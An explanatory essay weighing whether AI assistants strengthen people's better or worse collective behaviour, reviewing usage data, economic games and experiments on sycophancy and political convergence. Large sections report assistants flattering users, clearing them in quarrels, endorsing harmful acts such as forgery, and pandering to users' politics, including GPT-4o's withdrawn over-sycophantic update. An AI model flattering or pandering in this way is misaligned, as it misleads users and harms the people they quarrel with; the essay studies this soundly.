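# Do Widely Used AI Assistants Strengthen People's Better or Worse Collective Behaviour?

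## The question and its terms

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational system that runs on a large language model. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are the best-known examples. More than a billion people now ask these systems for facts, advice and help with tasks. Many requests concern someone other than the user, such as how to answer an angry sister or whether to tell a house buyer about damp. It is an open question whether the answers make people as a whole more honest, cooperative and reasonable, or more selfish, dishonest and divided. People disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the same words for different claims.

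The model underlying an AI assistant takes a string of text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then train it further to produce replies that a grader, often another model, rates as good. The grading matters here because a grader that rewards agreement will produce a different adviser from one that rewards frankness. Developers also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that goes to the model with every query, and they can edit it to change an assistant's manner without retraining the model.

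### Who uses assistants, and for what

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Adam Fry of OpenAI, who put the number at 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, up from one billion two months before. These counts somewhat overstate the number of people, since one person can hold two accounts. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 US adults, which found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Most of those who don't use them have no plans to start. So if assistants are changing American society as a whole, some of the change has to reach non-users through their neighbours and colleagues.

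The best evidence on what people ask comes from Chatterji and colleagues, who sampled 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They took one message from each and had a language model sort the messages by topic, so that no human read them. Practical guidance, which is advice fitted to the user, such as tutoring or a training plan, made up 28.8% of use. Seeking information made up 24.4% and writing 23.9%. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes these exact shares. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9%.

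The 1.9% figure can mislead. Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% is some 50 million messages a day about people's relationships and inner lives. The categories are also based on topic, not on who stood to gain or lose. A request to make an email to a colleague less apologetic counts as writing, and a question about how to contest a neighbour's planning application would probably count as practical guidance.

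Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the most common uses in mid-2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and images and other media had risen to 7.8% of messages. Personal use has also grown. "Self-expression" made up 9% of messages in June 2026, more than double its share in August 2024, according to OpenAI data in a Washington Post story carried by Newsday. That category includes casual chat as well as relationship advice, so it is not directly comparable with the 1.9%. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people ask what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of Claude conversations, and that 12% of those conversations concerned relationships.

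Surveys give higher numbers because they count people, including those who ask for comfort only once a month. One in ten American adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they use chatbots for emotional support. An Elon University poll, which Newsday's story also covers, found 27% for personal, emotional or social queries, a category wide enough to include entertainment. Use also increases and broadens over time, which a twenty-minute experiment cannot measure. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task.

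### Prosocial behaviour, and three hard cases

Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits others or the group, often at some cost to oneself. Common examples are giving, cooperating, telling the truth and apologising. The definition is workable, but it leaves open which group counts.

A gang member who goes to prison rather than inform on his friends makes a large sacrifice for their benefit. His conduct is highly prosocial within the gang, but it harms the gang's victims. Much cooperation, including price-fixing, helps the people involved and harms outsiders, so an experiment in which people become more loyal to their partners does not establish whether anyone else is better off. An answer about society as a whole has to include the effects on outsiders.

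Disruptive protest is hard to classify as prosocial or antisocial. People who block a road delay drivers who have done nothing wrong, and they would score badly on any measure of courtesy. They may also be losing a day's pay and risking arrest to help strangers. Whether the protest is prosocial on balance depends on whether the cause is good and whether the disruption serves it, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about that. An assistant that persuaded all would-be protesters to stay at home would make a society calmer but not necessarily better, so a fall in conflict is weak evidence of improvement.

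People can also agree on a false belief. If all the residents of a town think a safe vaccine is poison, they are united and may cooperate effectively to keep it out. When a question has a correct answer, researchers can check whether people who came to agree also came closer to the truth. They have no such check for questions of value, where agreement alone doesn't show that people's views have improved.

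### Collective behaviour

Collective behaviour is what a population does as a whole. Some of it is just the sum of what individuals do. If an assistant persuades each of a million people to give a dollar more to charity, charities receive a million dollars more. But collective behaviour also includes patterns that arise because people respond to one another, and an assistant's effect on those can't be calculated by adding up its effects on each person.

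The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a well-known illustration in 1978 using a riot, but the same reasoning applies to volunteers. A hundred neighbours are deciding whether to help clear their street. One will start alone, another will join once one person is out there, another once two are, and so on up to the last, who waits for ninety-nine. All hundred end up helping. Now suppose an assistant makes the second neighbour slightly more cautious, so that they wait for two volunteers instead of one. The first volunteer then works alone, and a small change in one person has cut turnout from a hundred to one. In other arrangements, large individual changes could cancel out.

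Most research is poorly designed to detect this. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) points out that much of the literature studies one person with one machine, while many real outcomes emerge from networks of people and machines. A one-to-one study could measure the neighbour's new caution quite precisely without detecting that the street was empty.

### Two games that stand in for social life

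Researchers cannot easily watch people being generous or selfish in private life, so they often ask participants to play games for money. Two of these games come up repeatedly.

In the dictator game, one person receives a sum, say $10, and decides how much to give to another person. The recipient cannot refuse or retaliate, so a player who cares only about money keeps everything. The amount the player gives measures generosity, or at least the wish to look and feel generous.

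The public goods game is about cooperation. In a typical version four people have $10 each and choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, whoever paid in. Each dollar a player contributes therefore returns 40 cents to that player and 40 cents to each of the other three. If player *i* contributes *c*ᵢ, that player ends with

10 − *c*ᵢ + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

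If nobody contributes, everyone ends with $10, and if everybody contributes everything, everyone ends with $16. But a player who holds back while the other three pay in full ends with $22 and leaves them with $12 each. A player always earns more by keeping the money, even though this reduces the group's total. How much people contribute tends to depend on what they expect of the others, so an assistant's advice can affect a player's opinion of the others as well as the player's own generosity.

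Both games leave out most of what matters in real-life dealings, such as history, reputation and the prospect of meeting again. But their players face consequences for their choices, unlike people who tick a box to say they would apologise.

### Three claims that go by the name of amplification

Amplification means strengthening a tendency people already have rather than introducing a new one. People who say that assistants "amplify" us may mean any of three things. A hypothetical example from the dictator game can illustrate the differences between them. Half the players lean towards a small gift and half towards a large one.

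| | Average gift, small-gift leaners | Average gift, large-gift leaners | Overall average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | $1 | $5 | $3 | $4 |
| The average rises | $2 | $6 | $4 | $4 |
| People move further the way they lean | $0 | $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Everyone becomes alike | $3 | $3 | $3 | $0 |

Amplification in the strict sense means that people move further the way they already lean. It strengthens both the better and the worse tendency, so the gap between them grows, but the average shifts only if the leanings are lopsided. If eight players in ten leaned towards the small gift, the same one-dollar move further in each player's direction would lower the average by 60 cents.

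The claims can also be true together. Gifts of $1 and $3 would mean that people had become more alike and less generous. Sameness can also do harm when the average stays the same, because people who all take the same advice can all make the same mistake. Yasseri and colleagues list correlated errors among the risks of combining human and machine judgement.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured the gap in an experiment with 1,500 participants. Each participant faced ten decisions, drawn from a set of thirty that included both games, and said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an assistant before everyone made a final choice. The assistant causes divergence if people with opposite leanings end up further apart than they would have without the chat, and convergence if they end up closer together. The experiment found convergence of 0.22 standard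 deviations on average. A narrower gap is evidence against amplification in the strict sense. By itself, it doesn't show whether people gave more or less, and people who share a leaning could still differ among themselves as much as before.

A standard deviation (SD) is a measure of how widely people differ. Where results follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. Researchers use it as a unit to compare effects on dollars, loneliness scores and opinions. If gifts in the dictator game had an SD of $2.50, an effect of 0.22 SD would be 55 cents, enough to shrink a gap of $4 to $3.45. On a bell curve, a rise of 0.1 SD in the average is equivalent to moving a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, and a rise of 0.5 SD to about the 69th. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Small shifts have proportionally more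 effect at the extremes. Moving everyone up by 0.1 SD raises the share of people more than two SDs above the old average from 2.3% to 2.9%, an increase of about a quarter.

### Sycophancy

The main reason to expect divergence is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or a fair judgement warrant. Anthropic's examples include agreeing that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side of the story. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, and neither is using a kind tone.

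Researchers measure sycophancy in ways that are not directly comparable. Anthropic had a classifier judge whole conversations and found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of those where users sought guidance. Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments for and against the user's leaning and found a slant towards it in most of their tasks. Both methods measure what the assistant wrote, not what the user then did. Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence even though the assistant was sycophantic by their own count.

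### Compared with what

Every claim about how assistants affect people depends on a comparison, often unstated, with what those people would have done otherwise. Someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel might instead have asked a friend, used a search engine, posted about it on social media for strangers to judge, or gone to bed and thought better of it in the morning. The same reply could be better than advice from a friend who takes sides, but worse than waiting until morning.

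Two sound experiments can seem to contradict each other when they make different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared using an assistant with having no chat at all. They note that Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in a 2025 experiment on personal conflicts, compared an assistant instructed to be sycophantic with one instructed to be the opposite, and found that users of the sycophantic one were less willing to make amends. This is good evidence about how developers should build assistants, but it doesn't show whether people would make amends more readily in a world without them, because everyone in the comparison used one.

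Taking assistants away does not settle the matter, because people replace them with different things. Zhao and colleagues had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and some for one day. When describing how their social lives had changed, some of the two-week group said they had taken their questions to friends, family or colleagues instead, but more reported little or no change. Anthropic's researchers had the text of users' conversations but also could not tell whom the users would otherwise have asked. Some users had told Claude that they came to it because they could not reach or afford a professional, so their realistic alternative may have been no advice at all.

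### The three views

Some people argue that assistants trained to please users tell them they are in the right, which makes users more selfish and less willing to repair a quarrel. Others argue that assistants draw on the same body of evidence and so pull people with opposite leanings towards the facts and each other, whereas social media rewarded the extremes. A third group thinks assistants have no fixed tendency, and that their effect depends on which developers, businesses, governments or users steer them, and for what purpose.

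They disagree on four factual questions. The most studied is how ordinary advice affects people's choices, and much of that dispute is about the right comparison. The second concerns delegation, in which an assistant carries out a task on someone's behalf, and whether people will let a machine lie for them when they would not lie themselves. The third is whether weeks of use weaken human ties even if each conversation does no harm. The fourth is whether effects on individuals spread, cancel out or add up once people start responding to one another.

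## The view that flattering advice makes people more selfish

The case that assistants strengthen people's worse tendencies usually starts with a quarrel. A man has upset his sister-in-law and asks an assistant whether he did anything wrong. The assistant, which has only his account, tells him he did not, and she never gets an apology. As a general argument this has five steps:

1. Assistants side with the user more often than other people would.
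2. People who hear that they are in the right become surer of it and less willing to make amends.
3. People nonetheless prefer an assistant that agrees with them.
4. Companies therefore keep supplying assistants that agree.
5. More than a billion people use assistants, so even a small effect per conversation leaves a great many quarrels unrepaired.

Most of the evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The paper reports tests of 11 models and three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The experiment on personal conflicts that Conlon and Schwardmann discuss comes from the same work.

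Earlier researchers mostly measured sycophancy as agreement with a checkable falsehood, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues study "social sycophancy", their term for excessive affirmation of the user's actions, views or self-image. An assistant that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" contradicts the user but still flatters them by saying what they hoped to hear. Such cases have no objectively correct answer, so researchers have to compare assistants with human advisers, and much of the dispute is about which humans to choose.

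### How often assistants take the user's side

Between March and August 2025, the researchers gave the models three sets of text. The first was 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was at fault. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in all of these posts. The third was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto university paperwork.

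For the advice requests and the harmful acts, GPT-4o sorted the replies into four groups: explicit approval of what the user had done or planned, explicit disapproval, approval by implication, and no position. Two students checked a sample. They agreed with each other 84% of the time on explicit approval versus disapproval, but only 49% of the time across all four groups, so the main measure leaves out the implicit and neutral replies:

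action endorsement rate = explicit approvals ÷ (explicit approvals + explicit disapprovals)

On the advice requests, the models averaged 87% and the human advisers 39%, a gap of 48 percentage points. The models cleared the poster in 51% of the Reddit quarrels and endorsed the harmful acts 47% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is easy to misread as a relative increase. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* described a model as 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm the user. On the advice requests, the only set with a measured human rate above zero, the models' rate was more than double the human one.

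Leaving out the implicit and neutral replies has a large effect in the other direction. An earlier version of the work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that these made up between 57% and 86% of replies to the advice requests, depending on the model. The models explicitly approved of the user's conduct in 25% of all their replies, about twice the human rate of 12%. They explicitly disapproved in 3%, about a sixth of the human rate of 19%.

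The result for harmful acts, such as forgery and lying, shrinks most. Explicit approvals made up about 10% of all the models' replies to statements about these acts, far less than half. The 10% is a minimum, because some of the omitted replies helped with the plan without commenting on it.

The 51% figure for the Reddit quarrels also calls for caution. The human rate for those posts is zero because the researchers picked posts whose top comment found the poster at fault. Other commenters may have disagreed. The models also had to give only a verdict, although they cleared the poster slightly more often, in 56% of cases, when they could write freely. The 51% is an average, and the models differed widely. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives a range from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen.

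Some disagreements were over small matters. One poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins. The top commenter pointed out that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up commendable.

Reddit may be an unusually harsh standard. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object that the human data came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where the norm is to argue, and cite Movva and colleagues (2026) in support. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) accepted that the experiments had established cause and effect but questioned the methods. Meng's main objection, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that highly rated online comments may not resemble real social life, where people also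 flatter one another.

In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is perfect, because people treat the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the quarrel as their baseline because users often see assistants as objective, and paid crowdworkers gave a similar result. They called it "an open question" whether friends and relatives would flatter as much as assistants do.

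Maier and colleagues got closer to a fair comparison. They gave similar instructions to a newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, and to human strangers, and had each discuss a decision about giving to charity with participants in a live text chat. Using prompts from Cheng and colleagues to score the chats, they found that 87% of the AI advisers affirmed the participant's choice at least implicitly, compared with 47% of the humans. The gap was 40 points even though only 3% of the humans challenged the participant outright. This is the best evidence that the first step of the argument still holds with a gentler human baseline and a more recent model.

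Researchers can also test for flattery without relying on Reddit's verdict, by retelling a post from the other party's point of view and giving both versions to the same model. A model that clears both narrators is siding with the user, unless neither narrator did anything wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses 1,591 such pairs. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 and compares replies from chat apps with those from the API, the programmers' interface. This comparison matters because Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o through the API, whereas most people use an app, which has its own system prompt.

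### What a flattering reply does to a quarrel

Two of the three experiments asked people to imagine themselves in someone else's quarrel. The researchers chose four Reddit dilemmas in which the top comment blamed the poster but GPT-4o did not. In one, a man and his pregnant wife spend Christmas at the house of his brother, whose wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. The man quietly tells his parents about the pregnancy, then tells his siblings too after they notice that his wife feels sick and isn't drinking. He asks them to keep it to themselves, but his brother tells his own wife, who cries for the rest of Christmas.

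Participants read this as if they were the man and then saw one of two replies. The flattering reply, an actual GPT-4o output, told him that he had been as cautious as he could and should not feel guilty. GPT-4o wrote the critical reply from the arguments in the Reddit comment. It told him that he was in the wrong, that he should have waited, and that such insensitivity probably explained why his sister-in-law was not close to his family. The last point seems to be a misreading, since the post suggests that she is not close to her own family.

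A sensible friend might tell him that he meant no harm and that he should ring her and say sorry, but neither reply gives that answer. People can owe an apology without having done much wrong. The researchers measured participants' views on wrongdoing and on repair separately. Participants wrote a message to the sister-in-law, then rated on a seven-point scale how right "their" behaviour had been. They also rated three statements about repair: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so that it would not happen again.

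In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling off a guest list, and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers used a system prompt to make one version of the assistant regard the user's conduct as justified and the other regard it as unjustified. They recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881, mostly because they could not recall a conflict close enough to one of four examples.

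| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, flattering v. critical | Willingness to repair, flattering v. critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

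In the first experiment, the average belief in being right was about 3.3 after criticism and 5.3 after flattery, on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. The effect was smaller in the live chat, where people discussed their own quarrels. Roughly converted from the published standard errors, the difference in willingness to repair was about 0.9 SD in the first experiment and about 0.26 SD in the live chat. The live chat is the better guide to ordinary use because people in a real quarrel already have an opinion, while participants given an imaginary one have little to go on except the reply.

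The messages participants wrote to the other party showed the same pattern. About 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. But the other party was fictional, so participants gave up nothing by apologising. The instructions also asked them to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, a question the reply had just answered for them.

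Flattering advice may make people more selfish because it rarely considers the other person. In the live chats, the flattering assistant mentioned how the other person might have felt in fewer than a tenth of its replies, while the critical assistant did so far more often. This analysis was exploratory, and the two assistants also gave different verdicts, so it cannot show which difference mattered.

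Two commonly proposed remedies did not help. A neutral, machine-like tone did no more than a warm, chatty one to reduce participants' belief that they were right or preserve their willingness to repair the relationship. Telling participants that an AI rather than a person had written the reply made no significant difference either, although they trusted replies labelled as AI-written less. The label only named the author, and the experiments did not test a warning that assistants tend to agree with whoever is asking.

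Flattery had more effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, and people seem to be bad at judging objectivity. In written comments after the live chats, 7% of those who had talked to the flattering assistant called it fair or unbiased without being asked, compared with 8% of those who had talked to the critical one. The other personal traits the researchers measured made little difference to the main results, so it does not seem that only vulnerable people are susceptible.

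### What the comparison leaves open

The critical assistant had a system prompt to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Average willingness to repair was about 4.7 after talking to this assistant and 4.2 after talking to the flattering one. The gap could exist because flattery made people less willing to repair, because criticism made them more willing, or both. To separate these effects, we would need to know the average for people who had talked to nobody.

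Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks a neutral comparison. They report that people often took neutral replies as approval, which is a reason to doubt that a neutral assistant would settle the matter. A group that had no chat would avoid this problem. Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group and found convergence. Maier and colleagues also included a group that received no advice, and donations of real money did not differ significantly between groups.

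The experiment still supports the narrower claim that people would probably be more willing to make amends if developers replaced GPT-4o and GPT-5 with a model that found fault by default. When the researchers gave those two models the live conversations, both endorsed users about as often as the flattering assistant had. But a model that found fault by default would also criticise people who had done nothing wrong.

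How much harm this does is hard to judge because nobody established who was to blame in the participants' own quarrels. The researchers had deliberately looked for conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side. An apology from someone who behaved badly benefits the other person, but a partner who always gives in to keep the peace may need to hear that they did nothing wrong, and would score as less prosocial for believing it. Lower willingness to repair the relationship is therefore clearer evidence of harm in the imagined quarrels, where there was an outside judgement, than in the real ones.

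The researchers also measured only what people said they intended to do within minutes of the conversation, not what they later did. Anger often fades overnight, so some people who saw no need to apologise may have done so the next day, and others who meant to apologise may never have done it. Neither system prompt allowed the assistant to suggest an action unless the user asked about one. An ordinary assistant might tell users that they were right and then offer to draft a friendly message to the other person, and the experiment could not measure whether such offers help.

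### Whether people prefer to be flattered

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones and were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. They also had more trust in the flattering assistant's competence and integrity. Anat Perry, a psychologist who wrote a commentary on the research (*In defense of social friction*, 2026), told Scientific American that the subtle flattery in chatbots' replies "makes us feel good".

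These preferences have the same weakness as the other results. People preferred an assistant that took their side to one instructed to condemn them, but no group had an adviser that agreed when they were right and objected when they were wrong. In the experiment with labels, believing that a person had written the reply raised willingness to return by 0.67 points, compared with 0.96 for flattery, so people who prefer a human adviser are not just looking for agreement.

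People also dislike some kinds of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire that its developers validated on 877 people, separates sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People thought better of assistants that scored high on excitement and worse of those that scored high on obsequiousness. The results were ambiguous for uncritical agreement, the component on which the argument about quarrels depends. But sycophancy was consistently associated with perceived empathy, so a company that removed sycophancy might make its assistant seem less empathetic. Meng similarly worries that franker assistants could seem less empathetic and that fewer people would use them.

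### From preference to supply

Users' preference for agreeable replies can make assistants more agreeable through both training and competition. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, so if people rate agreeable replies more highly, later models will agree more. A company whose assistant tells people unwelcome truths also risks losing them to a rival. On this view, the problem can arise without anyone intending harm, and a company that recognises it still cannot fix it alone. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem and call for regulators to require tests of models' behaviour before release.

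Bad advice is harder to correct when users don't discover that it was bad. Someone who follows a bad recipe finds out when they eat the meal, but someone who takes a chatbot's advice not to apologise may notice months later that a friend has stopped calling, and has little reason to blame the chatbot. When the harm is this hard to trace, a user's satisfaction at the end of the conversation is a poor measure of the advice's quality, and competition for satisfied users won't correct bad advice.

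The best-known episode supports both sides. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an excessively sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to The Decoder, the company admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users, which is the mechanism the argument describes. But the simplest version of the argument would not predict that the company would withdraw the update. The explanation may be that gushing praise annoys people but they don't notice quiet agreement, as the mixed results from the Social Sycophancy Scale suggest. There is also dispute about how much users' ratings cause sycophancy, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* tracks it through successive stages of training to find out where it arises.

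### From one quarrel to a billion users

A difference of 0.26 SD is small for one person, but it would matter across a population. Suppose a million people have each fallen out with someone, and half of them would apologise if left alone. If willingness to apologise follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.26 SD would cut that share to about 40%, or 100,000 fewer apologies. The calculation assumes that flattery accounts for the whole difference between the two assistants, that intentions turn into actions, and that the effect lasts until people have a chance to apologise. If any of these assumptions fails, the true number is smaller and could be zero.

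The number of people who ask an assistant about their quarrels is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice, but the survey covered only single people.

Effects could also build up over many conversations without being noticeable in any one of them. Cheng told Stanford's news service (Stanford, 2026) of a worry that people will lose the skills they need for difficult social situations. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, propose a mechanism they call norm leakage. An assistant answers at once, complies, and never takes offence. People who get used to this may carry the habits into conversations with other people, who expect patience and consideration in return. This would affect even users who never ask about a quarrel, so it is potentially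 the most far-reaching version of the argument. It also has the weakest evidence, because the experiments that Gu and colleagues cite suggest only short-term spillovers.

The argument is most worrying when both parties to a quarrel use an assistant. If each gets a reply that takes their side, both become more certain that the other should apologise first. The experiments studied only one party at a time.

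## The view that assistants draw people towards facts and agreement

People who expect assistants to reduce division have in mind questions like whether vaccines cause autism. Two people who ask this will almost always get the same answer, which is no. When two people ask about their quarrel, by contrast, they tell the assistant different stories, so it can take both their sides.

Three writers made this case in early 2026. Dylan Matthews argued in *Pro-social media* that assistants work like American network television from the 1950s to the 1990s, which gave most people the same account of the world. He contrasted this with technologies such as the printing press and social media, which he said expose people to more varied accounts and so drive their beliefs apart. The philosopher Dan Williams developed the idea in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Williams argues that social media moved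 influence from experts to the general public and that assistants will move some of it back, an effect he calls "technocratising". Hvylya reports that he compares assistants to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts and explain them to citizens. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times then tried to measure the effect.

Matthews's main example is an argument on Elon Musk's social network X after an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok, the assistant made by Musk's company xAI, whether Good had been trying to run the officer over. Grok said she had not, in front of many conservatives who wanted to hear the opposite. According to Matthews, Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

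### Why assistants might give everyone the same facts

Rival companies train their models on much the same text. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* lists Wikipedia, The New York Times and scientific journals among the largest sources for two earlier models, and notes that newspapers and academic publishers make up a far larger share of the training text than of the internet. Developers then train the models further to follow mainstream expert opinion. The economics writer Noah Smith, in an essay republished by Asia Times, writes that a Democrat mostly talks about politics with other Democrats, whereas a model has learned from what people in both parties write. Its answers should therefore be closer to the average view in the country than to the average view among the user's friends.

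But expert opinion and average opinion are often far apart, and a blog post, *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), objects that the argument treats them as the same. For instance, most economists think rent control does more harm than good, but it is popular with voters. Assistants could lead people to agree on either view, and the resulting policies would be opposites.

This view also depends on everyone using roughly the same system. Each user sees a different social media feed, while an assistant starts from the same model and usually the same system prompt for everyone. Matthews accepts that heavy users can customise an assistant until it behaves quite differently, but thinks few people do. Assistants tend to replace several sources with one. The Argument cites a study of Google searches in early 2026, in which the share that ended without a click rose from 54% to 72% when Google showed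 an AI-written summary.

Williams puts particular weight on manner, arguing that experts are often condescending and that people resist being put in their place, even by someone who is right. A doctor who has answered the same vaccine question hundreds of times may be short with the next parent who asks, whereas an assistant can politely go through that parent's specific doubts for an hour without getting tired.

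Williams's last argument, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, is that AI companies hope to profit by selling expertise, and false or partisan answers could damage their reputations and expose them to lawsuits. The psychologists Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* (2026), reply that the business is changing. OpenAI began showing advertisements to free users of ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks they were earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. OpenAI says that the advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel worry more that a company that sells attention gains when people keep chatting, and that people chat longer with an assistant that agrees with them. Someone who uses a free assistant to complain about the other party may never find out that its answers were wrong, whereas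 a law firm that pays for one has good reason to check them.

### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

Burn-Murdoch started with Americans' political opinions as recorded in the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey. The fullest account of what he did next comes from a critic, the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch, in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch set up language models to play the part of users, and told half of them what to believe on the basis of the survey. These simulated users then discussed politics with the main assistants. To estimate where each user would end up, he took a weighted average:

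new position = 0.8 × user's starting position + 0.2 × assistant's position

All the assistants nudged users away from the extremes. Grok drew them towards the centre-right, which moved most people to the right but moderated committed conservatives. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek drew them towards the centre-left. The assistants also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines. These theories are more common among people who post on social media than in the population as a whole.

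The direction of each nudge is a real finding about what assistants write, but the convergence comes largely from the formula. Suppose two users start at 0 and 10 on a ten-point scale, and the assistant takes position 5 with both. The formula moves them to 1 and 9, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 8. If the assistant instead flatters both users perfectly, taking position 0 with the first and 10 with the second, neither moves. The gap can widen only if the assistant's two replies are further apart than the users are. Critics fear that flattery makes people surer of what they already think, but under the formula that would count as no change.

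Rosen-Birch makes a related objection to the 20% weight, which Burn-Murdoch took from a *Science* study of persuasion. The models in that study were told to persuade people, unlike ordinary assistants. Rosen-Birch also doubts that one language model's response to another shows how a person would respond, and objects that the analysis ignores sycophancy. These are fair criticisms of any claim about what people come to believe.

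*Will AI Revive the Centre?* draws on a Bluesky exchange with Burn-Murdoch about the survey data to conclude that the questions exaggerated the differences between the parties, and that the far left of the scale was roughly Barack Obama's position. If so, some of the "extremes" that assistants drew people away from were quite ordinary opinions.

Assistants also seem to adapt their politics to the user. In *AI Pandering*, chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, recommended different news sources to people with different politics, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for extreme personas. Williams accepts that sycophancy and personalisation bias the answers, but argues that assistants will still be more reliable than most of the sources people would otherwise use. Because this claim is comparative, it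 could be true even if assistants pander a good deal.

The assistants also don't all lean the same way. In a Washington Post test reported in Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*, the model behind ChatGPT answered almost every political question with only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. People who rely on different assistants could therefore get quite different impressions of the same debate.

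### Grok as a fact-checker on X

Researchers can study real disputes on X because users can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true, and the answer appears in public. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied more than 1.5 million such requests made to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

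On 188 posts that professional fact-checkers had also rated, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%), according to the newer figures in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). This is good news about Grok, but it also means that experts don't agree on a verdict for many disputed posts. When a single assistant judges such posts for everyone, people get the same verdict, but not necessarily the facts.

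People on X do not all rely on the same AI fact-checker, either. Renault and colleagues found that Republicans were more likely to ask Grok and Democrats more likely to ask Perplexity. In an earlier version of their figures, the two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked and directly contradicted each other on 13.6%. In the researchers' experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading an AI fact-check made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But participants' responses depended on their party when they knew the fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity. If people come to see assistants as partisan, as they do newspapers and TV channels, much of the expected convergence will not happen.

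Assistants may confirm true claims that people doubt, which existing systems do not do. Most discussion of fact-checking is about false claims that people believe. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a verdict of true or false, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. Community Notes, X's other correction system, lets users write and rate notes on posts, but only notes that call a post misleading can appear publicly. Only 3.3% of the posts that people had asked Grok about carried a visible note.

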